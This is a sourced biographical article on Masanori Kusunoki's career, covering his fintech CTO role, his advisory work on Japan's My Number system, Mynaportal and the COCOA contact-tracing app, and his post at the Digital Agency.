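# Masanori Kusunoki's career, from the software industry to Japan's Digital Agency

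## Education and work in the private sector

Masanori Kusunoki (楠正憲, born 1977) is a Japanese technologist who worked for internet, software and financial technology companies and later took a senior post at the Digital Agency, the national body for government computing. While in the private sector, he advised the government on the computer systems behind My Number, Japan's identity number.

The Digital Agency (デジタル庁) builds and coordinates public digital systems. It opened on 1 September 2021, a year after the prime minister ordered the bills that created it, according to *デジタル社会の実現に向けた重点計画について*, a set of slides by Yamada (2022), a parliamentary vice-minister at the agency. In the agency's May 2026 organisation chart (デジタル庁, 2026), one group handles administration and overall coordination, another builds shared systems and standardises those of local governments, and a third builds public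 services around the My Number identity card. In July 2026 the chief cabinet secretary announced that the agency would also take over the secretariat of the government's council on AI and digital reform, as the Prime Minister's Office (首相官邸) reported in *デジタル行財政改革会議* (2026).

My Number (マイナンバー) is a 12-digit number that every registered resident of Japan receives. Public bodies use it for social security, tax and disaster administration, and they exchange the records they need over a dedicated network, so residents don't have to attach documents to many applications, according to the Digital Agency's *マイナンバー制度とは* ("What is the My Number system?"). Before the agency existed, government CIO advisers (政府CIO補佐官) were outside specialists who advised the government's chief information officer and the ministries on information systems. Some came from banking, including Mitsunobu Okubo, who had been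 chief technology officer (CTO) of Blue Lab, a venture of the Mizuho banking group, and served as a CIO adviser at the foreign ministry, according to Hosei University's *大久保 光伸* (2025).

### Education and first employers

Kusunoki was born in Kumamoto Prefecture, on the southern island of Kyushu, and has a degree from the Faculty of Economics at Kanagawa University, according to *Kusunoki Masanori*, a short profile accompanying an October 2018 article on Nippon.com. The profile doesn't give his graduation year or describe how he went from studying economics to working in computing.

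The Nippon.com profile lists three employers before 2017: Internet Research Institute, a Japanese internet technology company; Microsoft; and Yahoo Japan, which runs the Japanese web portal. A second profile, for his appearance at the financial technology conference FIN/SUM (2019), leaves out Internet Research Institute and shortens "Yahoo Japan" to "Yahoo". These differences seem to be of length rather than fact, since both profiles list the jobs they share in the same order. The Nippon.com profile is almost a year older and more exact, but neither was written while he worked at any of the three companies.

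The two profiles give little more than company names for these jobs, which make up the longest stretch of his private-sector career. Neither includes start or end dates, job titles, what he worked on at each company or what he thinks he learned there.

His other commitments narrow the dates slightly. FIN/SUM dates his work as an adviser to the government CIO from 2012, five years before he joined his next company. Unless he took a long break between jobs, he must have done that work while employed at Microsoft, Yahoo Japan or both. In 2015 he also became a representative director of OpenID Foundation Japan, which promotes standards for signing in to one service with an account held at another. Neither profile connects this role to his job at Yahoo Japan, so it does not show that he ran sign-in systems there.

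### Japan Digital Design

In 2017, Kusunoki became CTO of Japan Digital Design, a financial technology company belonging to Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG), one of Japan's largest banking groups.

The company grew out of the Innovation Lab, a unit inside MUFG. MUFG's *Digital Transformation Strategy*, a presentation from September 2017, traces the group's reorganisation of its digital work through a series of new divisions from 2015 onwards, and presents the lab as an attempt to break through the constraints of existing business operations. MUFG's announcement of the new company, *Establishment of Japan Digital Design* (2017), stated that, unlike the lab, it would recruit engineers from outside and work with regional financial institutions. Its products were to make banking operations more sophisticated and easier for customers to use. The presentation described a broader aim, a "frictionless"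 society that would join banking to other fields such as mobility.

MUFG made that announcement on 31 July 2017, when the plan still needed regulatory approval, and the company started work in October. finews.asia's *MUFG Fintech Unit Going Live* gave the launch date as 1 October and reported that 32 regional banks would collaborate. Both of Kusunoki's profiles give 2017 as the year he became CTO, but not the month. If he took the title only once the company was operating, he started between October and December.

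According to finews.asia, Japan Digital Design's starting capital of 3 billion yen came from MUFG and partner regional banks, though the article did not break down their shares. MUFG still described the company as its subsidiary in announcements the following year, and so did ExaWizards, a Japanese AI company in which MUFG's main bank invested. In its account of that alliance, ExaWizards described Japan Digital Design as working with other industries and relying on user-oriented design and agile development, meaning software built in short cycles and revised as people use it.

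The two profiles list Kusunoki as CTO but don't describe the job. MUFG set up the company to hire outside engineers and build software, so its CTO would normally choose the technology and oversee the engineers. Neither profile confirms that Kusunoki did this, or includes the size of his team or the decisions he made.

Two projects from the spring of 2018 give some idea of the work going on around him. The first was the MUFG AI Studio, set up inside Japan Digital Design. Until then, each company and department in the group had kept its own data and development environment for AI services. On 27 April, MUFG (2018) announced that it would pool these in the new studio and add resources from outside the group to develop its own AI models.

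On 14 May, MUFG (2018) announced a second project, in which Japan Digital Design and CrowdWorks, a Japanese company that matches freelancers with paid work, would set up a new company to develop financial services, again subject to regulatory approval. MUFG Bank decided to invest in CrowdWorks at the same time. Both projects fall within Kusunoki's time as CTO, and the AI studio in particular sounds like a CTO's responsibility, but the dates alone don't show whether he proposed either project, ran it or only knew of it.

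Nippon.com introduced Kusunoki as a specialist in blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, and he worked on international standards for it alongside his job. According to finews.asia, MUFG had begun a trial earlier in 2017 of "MUFG coin", a virtual currency that its employees could use to send money within Japan at any hour without a fee. The bank hoped to offer the coin to customers before the end of the year. Kusunoki's expertise was clearly relevant to these plans, but it is unknown whether that was why he got the job or whether he ever worked on the coin.

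His public appearances give a better idea of his interests at the time. The FIN/SUM profile lists him for three sessions in Tokyo on 3 and 4 September 2019. One was about Project Stella, in which the Bank of Japan and the European Central Bank studied whether distributed ledgers could support the systems that financial markets run on. Another was a workshop on repeated thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges, including the parts of an exchange's security that lie outside the blockchain. The third covered how financial companies should manage cyberattack risk as they adopted new technology. All three concerned the security or infrastructure of finance as a whole rather than a Japan Digital Design product.

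That conference is also the last dated evidence that he was the company's CTO. He left sometime after September 2019, but the month and reason are missing from the record.

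## Government advice and standards work before the Digital Agency

### The adviser post

Kusunoki began advising the government in December 2011, about seven months before he joined Yahoo Japan. FIN/SUM gives the start as 2012, but the CV in his 2015 slides on how companies should handle My Number, *企業のマイナンバー対応と情報セキュリティー対策*, is more exact. The Cabinet Secretariat, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, first hired him as a part-time adviser on the introduction of the number system (番号制度推進管理補佐官). In April 2013 he became a government CIO adviser in the Secretariat's IT strategy office, responsible for general coordination. From June to September 2015 he was also a CIO adviser at the health ministry.

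The title changed after the government appointed its first government-wide CIO. Until 2012, individual ministries had their own CIOs and advisers, but nobody oversaw computing across the whole government. That August, with the number system approaching, the government gave the job to Koichi Endo, a former vice-president of the electronics company Ricoh (Honda and Sudoh, 2018, *日本政府における政府CIO職の創出過程*). The job had no basis in law until 2013.

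Kusunoki still listed both adviser titles, and a similar one at the Cabinet Office, in his June 2021 slides, *日本のコロナ禍でのデジタル化とその死角*. He was also still CTO of Japan Digital Design, almost two years after the FIN/SUM conference. The IT strategy office closed when the Digital Agency replaced it, according to the agency's *新型コロナウイルス接触確認アプリ（COCOA）の取組に関する総括報告書* (2023), so his post there must have ended by then. The exact dates of his appointments come from his own CVs and have not been confirmed by Cabinet Secretariat staff records.

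The Cabinet Secretariat's recruitment notice, *政府CIO補佐官の募集について* (2019), describes government CIO advisers as part-time national public employees. Some worked for the IT strategy office, some for particular ministries and some for both. The notice's annex, *政府CIO補佐官の主な職務内容等* (2019), lists the duties of those in the IT strategy office. They advised on strategy, budgets, procurement and running costs, attended ministries' briefings to the government CIO, and tracked the problems that came up. Their duties did not include writing software, an omission that became important during the pandemic.

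### How public bodies exchange My Number records

Suppose a woman moves to a new town and applies for a benefit that depends on her income. The new town needs her tax record, which her old town holds. She gives the new town her My Number, and an official checks both the number and her identity. The new town then requests the record over the dedicated network, the Information Provision Network System, using a special code in place of her My Number. The old town sends back the tax information. She can later see a record of the exchange on Mynaportal (マイナポータル), the government's website for residents.

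A person's previous town keeps the original record. Municipalities still hold local tax records and pension offices still hold pension records, as they did before My Number. The Digital Agency lists this separation as one of the system's safeguards, along with encryption and limits on who can log in. Someone who broke into one office's files would not get everyone's tax, pension and welfare records at once.

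In his 2015 talk, Kusunoki argued that a stolen My Number was worth little to a thief. The number alone wasn't enough to impersonate its owner, because offices and employers also had to check identity. Looking up one's own records took a My Number card and a PIN. The law also punished people who passed on numbers for gain, with up to three years in prison for those who handled them at work, so data brokers faced a greater legal risk than with ordinary personal details. He contrasted this with the United States and South Korea, where businesses used identity numbers widely and thieves could profit more from them. The argument depends on Japan keeping those limits. It also covers only theft of the number, and a leak of the tax or health records behind it could do harm even if nobody could sell the number.

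In his June 2021 slides, he also pointed out weaknesses in the network. Neither it nor the separate network for resident registers could carry family relationships, so a town could look up one person's record from elsewhere but couldn't use the network to establish who belonged to that person's household. Another problem he noted was that government systems used different character sets for names.

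None of this means that Kusunoki designed the exchange. A government working group on record-linking technology had met seven times by the end of July 2011, months before his appointment. FIN/SUM credits him only with work on building the infrastructure behind the number system, and his own later biography uses similar words.

### Repairing the Mynaportal login

Kusunoki claims a more specific contribution to Mynaportal, which opened in January 2017 with a login that was hard to use. Residents had to connect a card reader, install Java and two other programs, and then change their browser's security settings. The team had chosen Java so that the site would work on Windows and Mac, but Chrome and Firefox were dropping the plug-in technology that Java relied on. Kusunoki had looked for a modern way to sign documents with a smart card in the browser, but none was available in time for the launch.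 Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for internal affairs, told the team to make the site usable without a manual before its full release.

According to Kusunoki's slides, the company building the system then withdrew, and he designed the new login method himself, working out the details with another supplier. He listed 14 options and the drawbacks of most of them. Web USB, for instance, worked only in Chrome, and an app that ran permanently in the background was too great a security risk. He wrote more favourably about browser extensions that could communicate with a small login program on the computer, and about a QR code that a resident could scan with an Android phone.

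The full release in October 2017 replaced the earlier programs and settings with a single login app. iPhone support came two years later, and the national tax agency's online filing service adopted the same method. This is his own account, and he blamed much of the original failure on others, citing officials who left too much to suppliers, suppliers who were inexperienced and cautious, and accounting rules that required a fixed price in advance. Still, the slides describe a specific technical job and explain the choices made in it, which none of his short profiles do.

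### Pandemic payments and vaccination records

In spring 2020 the government decided to pay every resident 100,000 yen. Kusunoki had sketched an application process in mid-March, as a mental exercise. Under his plan, residents could apply in advance by holding an identity document to their phone. Everyone else would get a letter with a QR code, scan it and type in a bank account.

The real process was much clumsier. Municipalities, not the national government, sent out the letters, so the government couldn't put a single series of reference numbers on them. The government also decided it couldn't accept online applications without an electronic signature, so applicants needed a My Number card. They had to type every family member's details because Mynaportal had no access to municipal household records. Until the end of July, the system also couldn't check whether a bank account existed.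 Many people made mistakes or applied when they weren't the head of the household, and town officials had to sort out these applications by hand.

The programme was nevertheless quick by earlier standards. Kusunoki noted that the first applications came 15 days after the announcement in 2020, compared with more than four months for a similar payment in 2009. By late September, 99.4% of the payments had gone out, compared with a final 97.7% in 2009. Since the money reached nearly everyone, his figures show that the trouble was mostly the work that online applications created for municipalities.

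Kusunoki proposed building a shared cloud system that would keep each municipality's data separate, and having residents register bank accounts in advance. The Digital Agency now runs a voluntary scheme for residents to register one account each for public payments, though there is no evidence that his proposal led to it.

The same slides list the Vaccination Record System (VRS) among his government projects. According to planning material from January 2021, the government wouldn't know how many people had received a dose if every municipality tracked vaccinations separately, and students or workers living away from their registered address would be hard to track. In the March design, municipalities uploaded their lists of residents, and vaccination sites recorded each dose by scanning a form. A municipal code and a voucher number identified the person. Kusunoki discussed the planners' choices,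 including whether to use My Number and whether to keep each municipality's data separate, but he didn't say which decisions were his.

### The contact-tracing app COCOA

COCOA was a smartphone app that warned people if they had been near someone who later tested positive for COVID-19. Phones exchanged anonymous codes by Bluetooth, and users who tested positive could choose to notify people they had been near. In *接触確認アプリ COCOA からの教訓* ("Lessons from the contact-tracing app COCOA"), Kusunoki (2021) described how he joined volunteer discussions about such an app in April 2020 and then sat on the government's expert panel. He was a CIO adviser at the health ministry from May to November that year, and was later on the joint team that took over the app.

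The planners' first big decision was whether to use a system that Apple and Google had announced on 10 April. Three Japanese groups were already working on their own apps, and waiting for the two companies would slow them down. But iPhones, which made up more than half of Japan's smartphones, blocked Bluetooth for apps running in the background, so an independent app would have worked only while the user kept it open. The planners chose the Apple and Google system because it solved that problem and protected privacy better. The system was limited to one app per country, under a public health authority, so the job went to the health ministry, which was already overwhelmed.

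The expert panel's concern for privacy also contributed to the developers having no early way to see faults on users' phones. Many tools that track app faults attach a permanent identifier to each phone, and the panel worried about using one in an app that the government was promoting as anonymous. Kusunoki admitted that there was also some wishful thinking, as people assumed that the app itself wouldn't cause major trouble because the phone's operating system handled most of the work.

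By 10 June the contractors had completed only part of their testing. Kusunoki wrote that ordinary project management called for a delay, but there was no sign that a few more weeks would produce a proper test system, and the volunteer programmers who knew the code would soon leave. Some people suggested a limited trial, but the prime minister had already promised a mid-June release, and the app went out to everyone on 19 June as a "preview". At first, users who tested positive couldn't register their result.

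The worst fault came with an update on 28 September meant to stop the app sending too many warnings. For each contact, the phone multiplied four scores, for infection risk, length of contact, days elapsed and signal strength. Under the new rule, COCOA warned the user only if the result reached 21. The developers didn't want infection risk to affect the outcome, so they entered a level of 0 and expected every phone to turn it into a score of 7. iPhones did, but Android phones turned it into 1, a difference that Google's documentation didn't explain. A contact with scores of 1 for length, 1 for days and 3 for signal strength therefore came to 7 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 21 on an iPhone, but 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 on Android. The signal score went no higher than 8, so no Android phone could reach 21.

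Android users got no warnings for more than four months. The failure affected about a third of the nearly 25 million people who had downloaded the app, according to *Suga apologizes for glitch in Japan's COVID-19 contact-tracing app* (2021), a Kyodo News report in The Jakarta Post. Reuters reported in *Japan’s COVID-19 app failed to pass on some contact warnings* (2021) that the ministry did not say whether the failure had helped the virus spread.

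The official inquiry, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *接触確認アプリ「COCOA」の不具合の発生経緯の調査と再発防止の検討について* (2021), interviewed 33 people. It accepted that the September release was to some extent unavoidable, because local health centres were struggling with so many needless warnings. Its main criticism was that nobody noticed the fault for four months.

There were at least two chances to catch the fault. A full test system was ready on 12 October, but the team tried it with the threshold lowered from 21 to 1 so that warnings would appear easily. Android phones could pass at that setting, so the test would not have revealed the fault. On 25 November an outsider described the problem on GitHub, the website where the ministry published the app's code. A contractor copied the report into a list on 4 December, but nobody judged how serious it was. The contractors reported the fault to the ministry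 only on 25 January 2021, after complaints on social media and in the press had prompted new tests. A corrected version came out on 18 February.

The inquiry found that ministry staff lacked technical knowledge, responsibilities among the contractors were unclear, and an adviser working one or two days a week could not make up for these problems. It found no evidence of a cover-up. Its report uses letters instead of names for the CIO advisers, so it does not link Kusunoki to any particular decision.

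Kusunoki broadly agreed with the findings but thought the causes went further back. The ministry had added COCOA to an existing contract because a new tender would have taken too long. The volunteers who wrote the app had no contract, which made it hard to hold anyone responsible for defects in their code. He acknowledged that a CIO adviser might have had the skill to deal with the GitHub reports, though doing so went far beyond the advertised job. He mainly recommended putting someone in charge of quality who did not report to the manager responsible for the deadline. As one of the people involved, he had an interest in blaming the system, but the inquiry's evidence on contracts and staffing supports much of his case.

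According to the Digital Agency's 2023 review, specialists in infectious disease had played little part in the decision to build the app, a problem he hadn't dwelt on. Users had downloaded it about 41 million times by November 2022, when the government began shutting it down. By then, doctors no longer had to report every case individually, and most patients could not get the code they needed to notify others.

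### Standards bodies and cryptocurrency exchanges

Kusunoki took on four posts in standards and industry groups between 2015 and 2019. He became a representative director of OpenID Foundation Japan in 2015 and still held the post in June 2021. Online sign-in was also central to his work on Mynaportal, but no source credits him with writing an OpenID standard. In 2016 he became an adviser to the Japan Blockchain Association, an industry group.

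The following year he became head of the Japanese mirror committee for ISO/TC 307, the international standards committee for blockchain and distributed ledger technologies. A mirror committee prepares its country's comments and votes, and its head helps members agree on a national position. According to FIN/SUM, his 2019 workshop on exchange thefts brought together people who had worked on international standards for exchange security for more than eighteen months. This suggests that his own standards work concerned exchange security, but FIN/SUM doesn't name a published standard or his part in one.

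In 2019 he also joined the board of the self-regulatory body for Japan's cryptocurrency exchanges. He had criticised the industry's security in his Nippon.com article *Second Major Hack Casts Doubts over Japan’s Cryptocurrency Security Systems* (2018). Thieves had taken about 7 billion yen in cryptocurrency from Zaif, an exchange in Osaka, on 14 September 2018, and the company didn't notice for three days. Kusunoki wrote that a daily comparison of Zaif's accounts with the funds it held should have revealed the theft by the next day. He also questioned why Zaif kept so much of its customers' money in a "hot wallet", which is connected to the internet.

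Customers had been told to use exchanges registered with the financial regulator, and Zaif was registered. Every registered exchange then operating had received at least one official order to improve its business, so registration was little help to customers in judging which were safe. Kusunoki thought it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to study those orders and the companies' accounts. Cryptocurrency exchanges had no equivalent of the independent body that set security standards for banks' computer systems.

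Kusunoki saw a deeper problem in that exchanges ran automatically, online and around the clock, while small start-ups often couldn't pay staff to watch them all night. Large bank transfers often passed through closed networks and a human check, which had stopped some attacks at the last minute. He accepted that strict rules might hold back new companies, but thought the size of the losses explained why many people wanted tougher rules for exchanges than for banks. He worked for a banking group when he wrote this, and the comparison favors banks. His point about Zaif doesn't depend on it, though, because a routine check of the balances needed no new regulation.

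### Advice to Fukuoka and Tokyo

Kusunoki became a policy adviser on information technology to the city of Fukuoka in 2015. He also advised the Tokyo Metropolitan Government on growth strategy and the use of technology as a Digital Transformation Fellow. All ten people on Tokyo's list of fellows from April 2020 were reappointed, so he had started before then. The list also included Haruyuki Seki, the head of Code for Japan, a civic technology group that proposed a contact-tracing app to the national government that month. By June 2021 Kusunoki's Tokyo title was Digital Service Fellow. Neither government's record of his appointment includes the advice he gave.

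## Posts and duties at the Digital Agency

On 1 April 2025, Kusunoki was a director-general (統括官) at the Digital Agency and headed its Digital Interoperability Framework Group (デジタル社会共通機能グループ). The agency's page of messages from its four group heads gives this title but not the date he took the job. He may have moved directly from his adviser post when the agency opened in September 2021, but this is unconfirmed.

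It is also uncertain whether he still has the job he held in April 2025, because the Digital Agency (2026) announced personnel changes on 1 June 2026 and issued a new list of its executives.

There is no confirmation that Kusunoki has ever been the agency's CTO. The agency has a CTO, but its organisation charts show the post without a name. He was CTO of Japan Digital Design before joining the agency, so the two jobs are easy to confuse. The engineer Masaki Fujimoto may have been the agency's first CTO in 2021, but this is also unconfirmed.

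### Directors-general and chief specialists

Each of the agency's four groups has a director-general, a deputy (審議官) and a list of projects to run. The agency's chief specialists, known as CxOs, appear separately on the charts. The Digital Agency's *Organizational Structure (Overview)* (2026) lists eight CxO posts, covering fields such as technology, architecture, cloud computing and information security. None of them has a group to run. This suggests that a CxO works on one specialty across the whole agency, while a director-general answers for a particular set of projects. It's unclear who has the final say if the two disagree about a project.

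Akira Saka, the chief information security officer, is one of the agency's CxOs. He came from the National Police Agency and worked on the Tokyo Olympics, according to 柳谷's *東京五輪→デジタル庁のセキュリティトップへ､｢侵入前提として強靱性を追求｣する警察庁出身CISOの手腕* (2026). Saka assumes attackers will sometimes get into government systems and aims to make those systems resilient when they do. That aim applies to every group's projects, including those in Kusunoki's group.

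The agency also has an Experts Unit of non-permanent specialists, which spans all four groups. It assigns them to projects based on their skills, according to its *Organizational Information*. A director-general can therefore draw on engineers or cloud specialists who aren't permanent members of the group.

For Kusunoki, the job was a large change from advising, because he now had projects of his own to answer for.

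### My Number and shared data

According to the Digital Agency's November 2025 chart (デジタル庁, 2025), the group's projects included the rules for My Number and the network that public bodies use to exchange records, which the agency was renewing. The group also handled the law on electronic certificates, which let people prove their identity online.

Another of its projects was the base registries, which are shared sets of official reference data. Public bodies that need the same basic facts, such as addresses, can use one register instead of each keeping its own version. The group was also working on data standards and quality. Common standards are meant to prevent mismatches such as the differing character sets Kusunoki had complained about in 2021.

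A different group, which provides services for citizens, handled the My Number card and Mynaportal. Keisuke Murakami headed that group in April 2025. Kusunoki had redesigned Mynaportal's login as an adviser, but he was not in charge of the site in his later post.

The group's work also overlapped with Kusunoki's earlier proposals for a shared municipal cloud system and registered bank accounts, though this doesn't prove the projects were his idea. By November 2025 the group was responsible for two laws on bank accounts, one for the voluntary registration scheme and the other for linking My Number to accounts. By May 2026 it had also taken on online software to help pay benefits, according to the Digital Agency.

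The May 2026 chart also included the Public Service Mesh, a system for sharing and using data the government already holds, and software for municipal service counters. Better data sharing could save residents from supplying the same information twice, but only if records are matched to the right person.

In 2023 it emerged that some My Number records had been linked to the wrong people, so an official could enter the correct number and still receive a stranger's record. Encryption and login controls would not catch this, because the official has permission to make the request and the network delivers the record linked to that number. Someone has to compare the record with other details, such as the person's name, date of birth and address.

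Kusunoki's 2025 title doesn't show that he was responsible for those faults. It is unconfirmed whether he headed the group in 2023, and the agency may have divided the work differently then.

### Municipal computer systems

The group's other large job was to standardise the computer systems that municipalities use for services such as resident registration, local tax and welfare. If every town has its own custom system, a change in national law can require separate alterations to each one. Common specifications should reduce that work and make it easier for a town to change suppliers. But the town first has to move its records and adapt its procedures while keeping its services running.

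The government set a general deadline of the end of March 2026 for the migration, but some municipalities have run late. A delay can be expensive if a municipality has to maintain its old system while preparing the new one.

In his April 2025 statement, Kusunoki argued that planners should consider from the start everyone who would use a system, including the officials who would operate it. He warned that the national government could raise costs and make more work for staff if it imposed a system without understanding each municipality's circumstances. He also wanted his colleagues to ask whether a proposed system was needed.

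The online applications for the 2020 payments, which made a lot of work for town officials, are a good example of what he meant. His warning is harder to apply to standardisation, which only works if municipalities give up some of their own procedures. He didn't say how much local variation the government should allow, or what it should do when a town's needs conflict with the common specifications.

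Kusunoki's group and the group that serves ministries, which Hideo Fuseda headed in April 2025, shared the job of helping municipalities standardise their systems and reduce cloud costs. They were also jointly responsible for the network between national and local government.

Standardisation is one of many projects in the agency's budget. The draft budget for the fiscal year starting in April 2026 was 519.8 billion yen, up 44.6 billion from the year before, according to the Digital Agency. Policy work and the agency's running costs made up 20.8 billion yen. The other 499 billion or so was for building and running information systems, including Mynaportal, the government's cloud service and systems for ministries. These totals cover all four groups, so they don't show how much money Kusunoki controlled.

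The Digital Agency reported that the same year's budget had a separate item of 320 million yen, up from 290 million, to encourage people to use My Number and its card and to register bank accounts for public payments. This item does not cover the cost of the computer systems behind My Number.

### Generative AI

The agency built Gennai (源内), a generative AI service for government staff. About 950 of the agency's roughly 1,200 employees used it between May and July 2025, and a trial for about 180,000 government staff was due to begin in May 2026.

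In the 2025 and 2026 charts, the Strategy and Organization Group oversees AI implementation, and the group serving ministries handles the rules for buying and using AI. Taiichiro Tomiyasu and Fuseda headed those groups in April 2025, so Kusunoki's job as a group head is not evidence that he led this work. His group might still supply data or shared systems for AI services, but that would be different from running Gennai or writing the government's AI rules.

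The 2026 budget also set aside 80 million yen for test datasets in different subject areas, which the agency planned to publish so that people could compare generative AI models. The previous year's initial budget had no money for this item.
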